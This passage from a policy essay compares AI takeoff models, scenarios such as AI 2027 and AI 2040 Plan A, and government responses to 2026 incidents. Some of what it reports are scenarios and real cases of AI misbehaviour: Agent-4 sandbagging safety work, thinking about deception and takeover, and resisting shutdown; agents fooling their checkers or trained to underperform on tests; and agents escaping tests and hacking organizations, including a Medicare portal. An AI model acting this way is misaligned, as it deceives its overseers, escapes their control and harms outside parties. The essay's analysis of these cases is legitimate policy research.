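*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one. Under the square-root law, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute does research a third as fast as the leader at the same capability, compared with only 13 percent as fast for Gan's follower. The table gives solutions to Gan's equation for both followers and for a third that learns nothing from the leader. All three start six months behind and at the same speed.

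| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch a halted leader | Follower reaches TED-AI if the leader races | Follower reaches TED-AI if the leader stops for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Gan's calibration) | 81% | 12.0 months | Month 27.5 | Month 48 |
| 33% (a ninth of the compute) | 53% | 8.4 months | Month 25 | Month 34 |
| 71% (no diffusion) | 0% | 6.0 months | Month 24 | Month 24 |

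An American halt would delay Chinese TED-AI by about 20 months with Gan's numbers, by about nine months if China makes full use of its chips, and not at all if China learns nothing from the United States. Whether American restraint would slow AI development worldwide depends on which of these cases is closest to the truth.

mtslive's *America First* makes this claim, admits that it is speculative, and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. That would be more useful than another estimate of the lag.

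The essay also suggests that slowing public releases might be enough, since foreign labs can distill only models they can access. Gan's equation can't represent this effect, because its diffusion term depends on the leader's best model whether or not it has been released. An analyst could split that term into distillation, which would depend on the best released model, and theft, which would depend on the best internal one.

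### Rules that protect the leader and endanger the world

A follower that is still racing can also cause a catastrophe. Gan uses the same danger formula for it as for the leader but assumes it accumulates safety knowledge half as fast. In his baseline, all danger ends when the first country reaches TED-AI, for example because that country intervenes to stop the other.

If the leader were the only country, the risk ceiling he selects would lower its chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the age limit on research models would lower it to 68 percent. When the follower is racing, both rules raise the chance of a catastrophe somewhere. The second and third columns of figures split this total by which country causes the catastrophe, so they add up to it apart from rounding.

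| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Chance if danger lasts until both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Age limit on research models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, idle compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
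| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |

The ceiling and the age limit do badly because they slow the leader late, near TED-AI. When the leader races, it finishes while the follower is only a little over a third of the way from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Under the ceiling, the leader spends a long time at high capability, which gives the follower time to get closer and a great deal to copy. At the closest point, if the leader halted, the follower could catch up in a month and a half. The world then has two sets of very dangerous models for months, one of them in a country that has done half as much safety research as the other.

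Fixed compute shares do better because most of their delay comes early, when there is less to copy. They still aren't safe, because even in the 5 percent case the follower causes three-quarters of the remaining risk, and cutting research further raises total risk. At a research share of 0.85 percent, with safety still at 25 percent, the leader's contribution to the risk falls to 4 points but the follower's rises to 64.

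Whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other matters as much as the choice of rule. If it can't (last column of the table), every policy in the table leaves at least an 86 percent chance of catastrophe, and the 12-month pause that looked best is barely better than racing. Someone using a single-country model would see none of this and would recommend the ceiling because it lowers risk by 10 points in that model.

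### The case for pacing alone

The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States begin with domestic rules even if China doesn't cooperate. American companies would have weaker models for Chinese companies to distill and worse algorithms for them to steal, so China would slow down too. The United States could use its lead to slow down, then speed up again if China came close to catching up. China might also adopt similar rules because it wants AI development to be safe. If it doesn't, the American experience would still help in designing a later agreement.

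Gan's results are consistent with the first of these claims, since his follower slows down when the leader does. They are not independent evidence for it, because he took the lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Gan and the AI Futures Project reach different conclusions partly because his rules stay fixed whatever the follower does, while the AI Futures Project would set its risk ceiling at a level that American action alone could achieve and relax it if China accelerated.

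The plan therefore depends on the United States noticing in time that China is close. Under Gan's fixed ceiling, it would have as little as six weeks to notice, decide to speed up and do so. With a 5 percent research share, the shortest catch-up time is four and a half months. Speeding up again is also risky, because the leader would be advancing fastest at the most dangerous levels of capability.

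Parrack is less worried about losing the lead, because a compute advantage increasingly translates into research speed as AI improves. Gan's calibration partly supports this. If the leader pauses for three years from the start, the follower overtakes it, but the leader restarts with far more compute and still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6, about five months before the follower. But with the nine-to-one compute ratio in place of Gan's own numbers, the follower would reach TED-AI in month 34, while the leader was still paused.

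Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool all its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. In that case, if three American labs had equal shares, the ratio would be three to one, and China could catch a halted leader in six to seven and a half months instead of a year. That is little more than the lead itself.

Whether China would follow suit is outside Gan's equations, where the follower always races. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. On that view, American pacing could help by narrowing the gap, but it would also give China a reason to keep racing until it had drawn level. (Gan's paper goes on to analyze such an agreement as a game between the two governments.)

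China could also become safer without slowing down. Gan models a follower that adopts half of the leader's safety progress, in the harsher case where danger lasts until both countries finish. When the leader devotes 7.7 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 90 to 35 percent. The AI Futures Project's publication rule for safety research would be one way to share this progress. This is probably the best argument for acting alone, because it requires only that Chinese labs read the research and use it, without Chinese restraint or an American victory.

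The AI Futures Project also argues that American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so in a race China might get superhuman AI soon after the United States builds it. If companies slowed down while improving security, they could gain a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most. In Gan's equation, better security means a smaller δ. Under his Proposition 5, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting diffusion by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time, and so does cutting the follower's own research by 10 percent.

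For larger changes, security helps more than a chip restriction. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses all the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent in the baseline. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what a chip restriction would do, raises the catch-up time only to 13.3 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent. This ranking depends on the 81 percent figure, because security helps less against a follower that relies mainly on its own research.

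Anthropic argues that stopping distillation and export-control evasion could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If all diffusion stopped on the first day and the leader kept racing, Gan's follower would reach TED-AI 31 months after the leader, compared with nine and a half months in his calibration. The follower with a ninth of the compute would reach it 17 months after the leader instead of seven. Anthropic's range is therefore plausible under these equations only if almost all diffusion stops, including the spread of ideas that researchers publish or take to new jobs.

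## Political turning points chosen by scenario authors

A written scenario can include the legislatures, elections and rival governments that takeoff models leave out. The author picks a date and a decision, such as a vote or a treaty, and then adjusts compute, research speed and the gap between countries to fit. The author, not a model, decides the political outcome at this branch point, but the numbers that follow may come from a model, a quick calculation or the author's sense of what is plausible.

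The AI Futures Project has written two long scenarios in which it chose the political turning points. One is a forecast with two endings, and the other recommends a policy and imagines that governments adopt it.

### The committee vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. By September its newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human but is misaligned. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, which suggests that it has been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that its work gives it no reason to have. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two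 months behind.

In AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks an OpenBrain team's memo to the New York Times in October. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees to manage OpenBrain jointly. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, while the CEO proposes more safety training and monitoring at almost full speed. The scenario then splits into two endings with different outcomes for humanity. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

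Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. But the leak and the backlash come before the split, so both endings share them, and a modeler can't use the story to estimate how much public anger would change such a decision. Kokotajlo and colleagues also attach no probability to the vote, so the narrow margin doesn't mean they thought the odds were nearly even.

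| Date | If the committee continues | If the committee slows down |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at 60 times human speed | Safer-1 replaces Agent-4, and AI's speed-up of research falls from 70-fold to 20-fold |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 replaces Agent-4, and China is three months behind | OpenBrain's share of world AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials | China has drawn level |
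| January to April 2028 | Agent-5 continues to redesign itself | OpenBrain has an aligned model in January and superintelligence in April |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field | The United States and China agree on a treaty |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone | A bloodless coup brings elections to China, and countries join a US-controlled world government |

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts the links between copies of Agent-4, then shuts it down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, which brings its share of the world's AI compute to 50 percent. The United States has about 70 percent, but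 the rest is too scattered, too hard to secure or needed elsewhere.

Pooling the chips undoes part of the slowdown. OpenBrain now has 2.5 times as much compute, which under Gan's square-root law would make its research about 1.6 times as fast. Combined with Safer-1's 20-fold speed-up, that is roughly equivalent to a 32-fold speed-up on the old chips, a little under half of what Agent-4 provided. OpenBrain also has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and by February it is ahead again. A model that treats the world as one economy would not show these effects because the transfer leaves the world's total compute unchanged.

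In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, only about five months after Agent-5 appears in the race ending. By the presidential primaries in March, voters mostly want AI development to stop, but it continues. Researchers use the extra months to find an alignment method that works, and they have an aligned model by January, three months after the vote. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a few months would probably not be enough in reality.

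The authors wrote the race ending first by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular outcome. They then returned to the vote and wrote the second ending around what would most likely keep humans in control. That ending required a successful alignment method and required the heads of rival companies to accept token payments for their compute instead of suing.

When an analyst runs a takeoff model with and without a cap, only the cap differs. *AI 2027* changes the vote between its endings, but it also makes different assumptions about how well things go afterward. The difference between the endings is therefore not an estimate of the vote's effect.

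### Which numbers came from models

The AI Futures Project published five research supplements with the scenario, on timelines, takeoff, compute, AI goals and security. In a later discussion with readers, Kokotajlo said that the supplements had meaningfully influenced the story. But he also said that the team had worked on the scenario and the supplements in parallel for months, changing each in response to the other, rather than finishing the models first and then writing down what they predicted.

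The compute forecast influenced the scenario most directly. The team had a first version in early 2024 and used its results, and those of later versions, directly in the scenario. Early work on AI goals also directly led the team to give the scenario's AIs goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. The team used the security forecast partly as a check, which confirmed that China would probably steal an OpenBrain model, and partly to inform decisions about the cyberattacks.

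The team used the timelines and takeoff models mostly to check the story. A practice scenario, which the team largely scrapped, had used a simplified version of Davidson's takeoff model. Later takeoff work helped the team choose milestones and decide how much AI would speed up research at each one, but Kokotajlo couldn't remember whether it had changed the pace of the story. He had originally set the arrival of artificial general intelligence in 2027 because that was his median estimate. When later modeling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, the team kept 2027, which was still his single most likely year. Rewriting would have taken a lot of time without changing the implications much. If the model had made 2027 look implausible, they would have rewritten the story.

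None of the five supplements forecasts politics. The authors could draw on background research, expert interviews and role-play exercises, but the committee, its vote and the use of the Defense Production Act are their own judgments. A reader who sees the vote alongside a 20-fold speed-up and a 50 percent compute share could easily assume that all three have the same kind of support.

### Plan A, a recommended branch

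*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the US-China deal that Davidson criticized for letting chips pile up. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government does what the project recommends.

In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI may be the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. The candidates debate options ranging from racing China to making a deal with it. The authors leave open who wins, but the winner carries out the policy they campaigned on. In 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down together.

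Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to Plan A, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones and move them to data centers that both can inspect. They then raise a ceiling on AI capability together. Around 2035 they pause at top-expert-dominating AI and set those AIs to work on alignment while guarding them closely. In 2040, once the countries are confident the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

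The deal slows AI development enough to prevent a takeoff that lasts only months, but it still allows enormous economic change. According to Rodriguez and Cox, world output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032 or 2033, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

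After 2029, capability in Plan A rises only as fast as the two governments allow, so a takeoff model can't produce the dates of 2035 and 2040. Such a model can still help estimate how long the deal could safely last. The AI Futures Project has combined a model of AI progress with a model of secret computing sites. According to Alexander, the project estimates that a country using the missing 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

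Gan's square-root law gives a similar answer. Suppose China has a tenth of the world's compute and hides 1.5 percent of it, while a leading lab would have a fifth of the world's compute without the deal. The secret project would have 0.75 percent as much compute as the lab and do research about 9 percent as fast, so it would need 11 to 12 years to do what the lab does in one. This crude calculation holds both stocks of chips fixed, and the secret project could go faster by using the algorithms that Plan A requires companies to publish.

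The ten-year delay of superintelligence in "Plan A" is also a plot choice, not a finding about what such a deal would achieve. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wanted its scenarios to have different default years because it is uncertain about timelines. Plan A uses 2030, which was Larsen's median, though Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner. Alexander says that superintelligence comes so soon after the handover in 2040 only for "narrative flow". If the AIs advised waiting until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should wait.

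Unlike the vote in *AI 2027*, this branch has a rough probability. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Since a signed deal has roughly even odds of breaking down before 2040, the chance that governments sign it and it still works then is about 2.5 to 10 percent. The chance that events also match the story's dates and growth rates is much lower.

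### Starting from variables instead of a date

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. This means listing the factors that matter, giving each a few possible values and looking for combinations that make sense together. CFG chose five scenarios that were plausible and very different from one another. It arranges them by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of advanced AI is, though it says that neither dimension has a precise definition.

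CFG calls one of these scenarios "The Plateau". A shortage of training data limits progress, and AI agents learn to fool the systems that check their work. American investment stalls, Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 the frontier has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. The scenarios are meant to test policies in different worlds. A licensing rule for giant training runs, for example, would matter much less in The Plateau than in a world where a few companies were racing to build the largest model.

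Presenting five scenarios side by side makes readers less likely to mistake one of them for the forecast, and CFG says they are "not predictive". But five is a small, hand-picked sample. Even six factors with three possible values each would give 729 combinations.

CFG's two dimensions also leave out why progress is slow, which a takeoff modeler needs to know. A data shortage in one scenario and a strict law in another could slow progress to the same speed. If the legislature repealed the law, labs could use the chips and ideas that had built up in the meantime, but repealing a law would not end a data shortage. A story that includes the political decision shows this difference, because the author has to say what happens when the decision changes.

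### What detail can expose

Kokotajlo argues that detailed scenarios are useful because many plans turn out not to work when someone goes through them step by step, a test he calls "scenario scrutiny". He found a problem in his own plan this way. In *AI 2040*, nothing important happens until the deal with China, and he told Lawfare that he may regret this. A takeoff model with a single date for the start of the slowdown could not have revealed that problem. Kokotajlo now favors starting with domestic rules, as in the AI Futures Project's August proposals, partly because they might be easier to achieve.

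One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, wrote a short story challenging the idea that regulators should ban dangerous algorithms. In the story, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. American regulators have only 200 staff and are also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time they react, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The reader concluded that this kind of regulation could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

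Plan A needs a much larger slowdown than that, since it stretches roughly one year of development into about eleven. If the reader is right about algorithms, the limits on training would have to cause nearly all of that slowdown. The reader would prefer to dismantle the chip industry, which is easier to inspect. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then be a bigger threat, because nobody else would have advanced AI.

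Another reader, responding to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thought the pause itself was implausible. The reader argued that with millions of AIs at the level of top human experts, somebody would produce superintelligence within a few years. Under Plan A, those AIs work in guarded data centers, and rules limit what they may study. The argument would be true if they could research anything they liked, so the objection is a prediction that the rules will fail. Algorism, which also criticizes Plan A for missing something important, credits its year-by-year detail with making this kind of criticism possible.

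Stories can also include causes that a takeoff model's equations leave out. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 from a leak, after OpenBrain has shown outsiders only older models. The secrecy delays the political reaction, then makes it angrier. A modeler could represent this by tracking public knowledge separately from the best AI's capabilities, but probably wouldn't think to do so when working from a curve of effective compute.

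Other authors can also change a scenario's assumptions and write out what follows. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) starts from *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind, and has Agent-4 resist being shut down. This is a manual sensitivity test, but a new author also makes many other choices, so it is hard to tell which change caused a different ending.

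### Selective optimism and choices that look like results

A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticize *AI 2040* objected that its optimism is selective. *AI 2040* depicts an unusually wise American government but assumes that the United States and China will distrust each other and race unless a verified treaty stops them. The consultant thinks both governments may become cautious for domestic reasons. Republicans fear AI censorship, Democrats fear powerful technology executives, and the Chinese Communist Party fears instability. By treating a race as the default, the scenario could make one more likely.

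Readers also can't easily tell which parts of an optimistic story its authors want. The handover to AI in 2040 could be the best outcome they can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes or the one most likely to persuade readers. The consultant would prefer a far slower handover and advised removing every date after the deal, because the pace should depend on alignment research and how citizens vote. With "2040" in the title, many people will hear only that AI safety advocates want to hand over power by that year.

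The AI Futures Project has accepted some of this criticism. Kokotajlo has changed his mind about domestic regulation, moving closer to the consultant's view, and the plan lets the pause continue as long as alignment remains unsolved. He rejected the further charge that the team had uncritically accepted the idea of a sudden takeoff even though AI's effects on the world had lagged far behind its test scores. He pointed to his forecasting record, which includes underestimating AI companies' revenue, and argued that speeding up research inside the labs is itself a real effect, probably the most important one.

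Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, dislikes the scenario format. He argues that a scenario fixes its assumptions in advance, makes it easy to favor a particular outcome, and mixes predictions with recommendations. He also thinks that so much detail creates a false sense of coherence. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replied that favoring an outcome is difficult in a consistent story, because the team often had to drop ideas it liked when they clashed with other parts of the plan. It conceded that mixing prediction with recommendation is a problem, and said it had written a list of assumptions partly to reduce the confusion. It considers ordinary policy papers worse because they let their authors avoid making real claims about the future.

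The reply is convincing about consistency, but a consistent story can still be unlikely. If a scenario has ten important steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance. An eleventh step would make the story more vivid but less likely. The low probability is harmless if readers treat the scenario as one possibility among many, but *AI 2027* has a green button for the good ending and a red one for the bad. One critic argued that this layout pushes officials to support pooling compute under the White House, whatever the authors intended. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending is not their recommendation, although they endorse the choice to slow down.

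Scenario authors could reduce the confusion by stating the odds at each branch point and marking which dates they chose for the story. They could also say how the branch would change if AI progressed at a different speed. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked for this for Plan A, while accepting that it would take much more work. A president who expects superintelligence in 2045 has much less reason to sign the deal in 2029, so moving the default date 15 years later could remove the branch.

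## What is lost when policy does not respond to events

An exogenous shock has the same date and size whether AI turns out to be harmless or breaks into a hospital's computers every week. Real governments would react very differently to those two cases. Leaving out their reaction saves a lot of guesswork but distorts the results, and an analyst can calculate part of the distortion.

### The missing loop

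Takeoff models compute how rules affect the growth of AI capability, but not how that growth leads governments to change the rules. More capable AI causes more serious accidents, replaces more workers and makes its owners richer. These effects change what voters want and what companies lobby for, and after a delay, governments change the rules.

It is easy to assume that this loop slows AI down, but several of its links do the opposite.

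| What more capable AI brings | Likely political result | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and hacks | Investigations and limits on labs | Slower |
| Job losses | Limits on the use of AI at work | Slower use, but possibly faster research |
| Wealth for AI companies | More money for lobbying and campaigns | Faster |
| Progress in a rival country | Fear of falling behind | Faster |
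| Dependence on AI services | Limits cost voters and agencies more | Faster |

The leading AI companies are already rich enough to outspend almost any group that wants to restrict them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in late September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Companies this rich can also pressure the officials who apply the rules. The AI Futures Project's own proposal relies on outside assessors, and it expects companies to pressure them to judge that their AIs aren't risky.

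Fear of rivals already affects American policy. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he worries that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Gan notes that the rival country has the same fear, so each country's acceleration gives the other a reason to accelerate.

The evidence on dependence is mixed. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 40 percent of frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11 percent of people who rarely or never used it. But 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the 66 percent among all Americans. People who like AI are also more likely to use it, so the poll can't show whether using it changed their minds. It also can't show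 what they would say after a law took away a service they relied on.

Analysts who add a "backlash" to a takeoff model usually include only the political effects that slow the takeoff. If the effects that speed it up turn out to be stronger, the analyst will have given the shock the wrong sign.

### Wrong dates, fixed strength and passive firms

A shock with a calendar date has its smallest effect when takeoff is fast. Suppose an analyst isn't sure whether the path from the Automated Coder to TED-AI will take 18 months or 36, and models a rule that starts in month 15 and cuts research from 50 to 10 percent of a lab's compute. Under Gan's law of progress, the rule delays TED-AI by 3 months in the fast takeoff and 11 months in the slow one. If the same rule instead starts when capability is a quarter of the way to TED-AI, the delays are 6 and 8 months. The average delay is about seven months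 either way, so an analyst who reports only averages will miss the difference.

The strength of a shock also stays the same as evidence arrives. Two rules in Gan's paper on risk ceilings, one fixing compute shares and the other limiting monthly risk, show how much this matters. He sets both to delay TED-AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes. If it is only half as productive, the fixed shares still cause a 12-month delay, but the ceiling causes a 25-month delay because the lab has to wait until it can meet the limit. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the ceiling's delay is 52 months. A real government might give up on the ceiling long before then, but it would hardly ignore evidence that safety research was failing.

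Governments can also repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Modeling regulation as a permanent shock therefore overstates the harm from such a rule, and it probably understates how strict governments would become after a disaster.

In models that treat policy as an external shock, firms often do nothing until the policy begins. Real firms prepare, as Chinese chipmakers did when they stockpiled foreign memory. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data in advance and save it. If stricter limits depended on test scores, companies might also train their AIs to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks to see what they can really do.

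### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that large statistical models could not predict the effects of a new policy. Their equations summarized past behavior, such as how much firms invested when taxes changed. But that behavior depended on what firms expected the government to do next. A new policy would change those expectations, and the old equations would no longer predict what firms did.

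One of Lucas's examples was an investment tax credit. Firms that expect the credit to end soon will buy equipment early to get it, while firms that expect it to last have no reason to hurry. A forecaster therefore can't use the estimated response to one kind of credit to predict the response to the other.

The critique applies most strongly to numbers in takeoff models that describe choices, and hardly at all to some others. Davidson's growth rates for chip spending assume that investors recognize AI's potential and don't expect a government to stop them. Gan assumes that the leading lab uses half its compute for research, but a lab that expected a research limit next year might use much more this year. His estimate of how much China learns from American labs describes a period when those labs released most of their best models.

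The critique applies least to engineering facts. The number of FLOP needed to train a given model with a given program does not depend on what the developer expects Congress to do. The critique applies somewhat more to the return on experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's history, because that return partly reflects which experiments researchers chose to run when compute was plentiful.

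*GATE* avoids some of the problem because its planner chooses investment again whenever the user adds a policy. Economists responded to Lucas's critique similarly, by modeling decisions rather than the patterns they produce. Part of the problem remains because a planner who owns the whole economy doesn't decide as a frightened company would.

A model that replaces a shock with a feedback equation can still be open to the Lucas critique. Suppose an analyst finds that each disclosed incident makes a new law 5 percent more likely. Companies that learned of this pattern would have a reason to disclose fewer incidents, and the pattern would change.

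### How quickly a government would have to act

The table shows how far capability gets on Gan's full-speed path, which reaches TED-AI in month 18, while a government prepares its response.

| Capability when the government starts to react | Month | Capability after 3 more months | After 6 more months | After 12 more months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Automated Coder) | 0 | 4% | 10% | 29% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 18% | 30% | TED-AI |
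| 25% | 11.0 | 41% | 75% | TED-AI |
| 50% | 15.1 | TED-AI | TED-AI | TED-AI |

A government that starts to react at the halfway point and needs six months will act in month 21, three months after TED-AI. A government that starts a quarter of the way through has seven months before TED-AI. If it also needs six months, capability will have risen from 25 to 75 percent by the time the policy begins.

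A late policy also achieves much less. Suppose the government cuts research to 10 percent of compute. If it does so in month 11, the cut delays TED-AI by six months. If it starts to react in month 11 but needs three months to act, the cut delays TED-AI by about four months, and if it needs six months, by about one.

A slower takeoff gives the government less extra time than one might expect. In Gan's 36-month version, the second half still takes only about four months, so a government that waits until the halfway point and then needs six months to respond is again too late.

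Governments can't observe Gan's capability index, so they would probably react to harm, which makes the timing worse. Gan assumes that danger rises steeply with capability. His formula puts only 9 percent of the total danger in the first quarter of the capability range and three-quarters in the second half. If smaller accidents follow the same pattern, the public will have seen few of them by month 11, when the government has to start acting.

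A response that was once fast enough can also become too slow while capability does not advance. In Gan's model of a pause, a rival needs 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start but less than six months after two years, because it keeps accumulating chips.

### What happened in 2026

The loop had a small test in 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. The European Union, Australia and the United States all responded in quite different ways.

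OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organizations during testing. By October 14, the EU's AI Office was questioning both companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

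*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January, though the European Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Investigations opened in either month would start five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure. They could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, but an investigation by itself doesn't slow research.

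The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, soon after the Hugging Face disclosure, but the EU had set that date in its AI Act two years earlier. An analyst working only from dates might mistake this for a very fast response. The information requests are better evidence that the incidents prompted a response, because the requests were about those incidents.

However, the AI Act may not cover those incidents. It exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it applies to models that escape during testing. If they are right, legislators would have to amend the act first, which would add a second and probably longer delay.

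### The Medicare breach

Australia's response is easier to date because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the breach. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending when it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

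| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 2026 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| November 10 | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 144 |
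| 2027 | The government expects to introduce an AI safety law | At least 196 |

OpenAI took 83 days to find the breach in its records and report it, and the government took another 61 days after the email to accept the recommendations. More than half of the delay therefore came before any official could have reacted. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

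These delays would matter a great deal during a takeoff. If a similar breach happened in month 11 of Gan's path and the government took 144 days to produce a plan, capability would be 57 percent of the way to TED-AI by then. If the company reported the breach at once and the government took 61 days, capability would be 35 percent of the way there. In either case, the plan would still have to become law.

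Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists a recommendation that the Australian government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. If such a rule passes and companies obey it, ministers will hear about the next breach sooner, which shortens part of the delay before the government responds. A model that kept the delay measured in 2026 constant would then make later governments respond too slowly.

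It is less clear how much of the policy the breach caused. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the planned regulator as a response to the breach. But The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) and The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) both report that the government was already escalating its rhetoric about AI before the breach. Information Age says the breach gave the government "more fuel" for a law in 2027, which seems about right. The breach may have brought the law forward or made it stricter, but Australia might well have passed one anyway.

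### The employees' letter and the American response

In the United States, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for restraint on July 28 in "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter behind the AI Futures Project's August proposals (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

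Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum behind such proposals to the summer's leaps in capability. If so, the letter skipped most of the loop, because the employees were reacting to what AI could do rather than to public anger or a series of accidents. Much of the bad news, including the Medicare breach, became public only later. The companies' endorsement also shows that industry influence doesn't always speed up AI development. But a company may support an industry-wide slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, and Axios reports that none of the labs thinks it can take that risk.

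On September 29, nine weeks after the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The one-page document provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu says it makes industry self-regulation the official American response to the summer's safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, who favors slowing down, signed it but called it only "a start".

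The accord doesn't limit compute, research or deployment. An analyst could record it as a response that took nine weeks, but a model that treats every response as a slowdown would give wrong results. The dates also don't show that the letter caused the accord. The letter asked for an international effort to pace AI, but the president agreed to something else.

### What changed in public opinion

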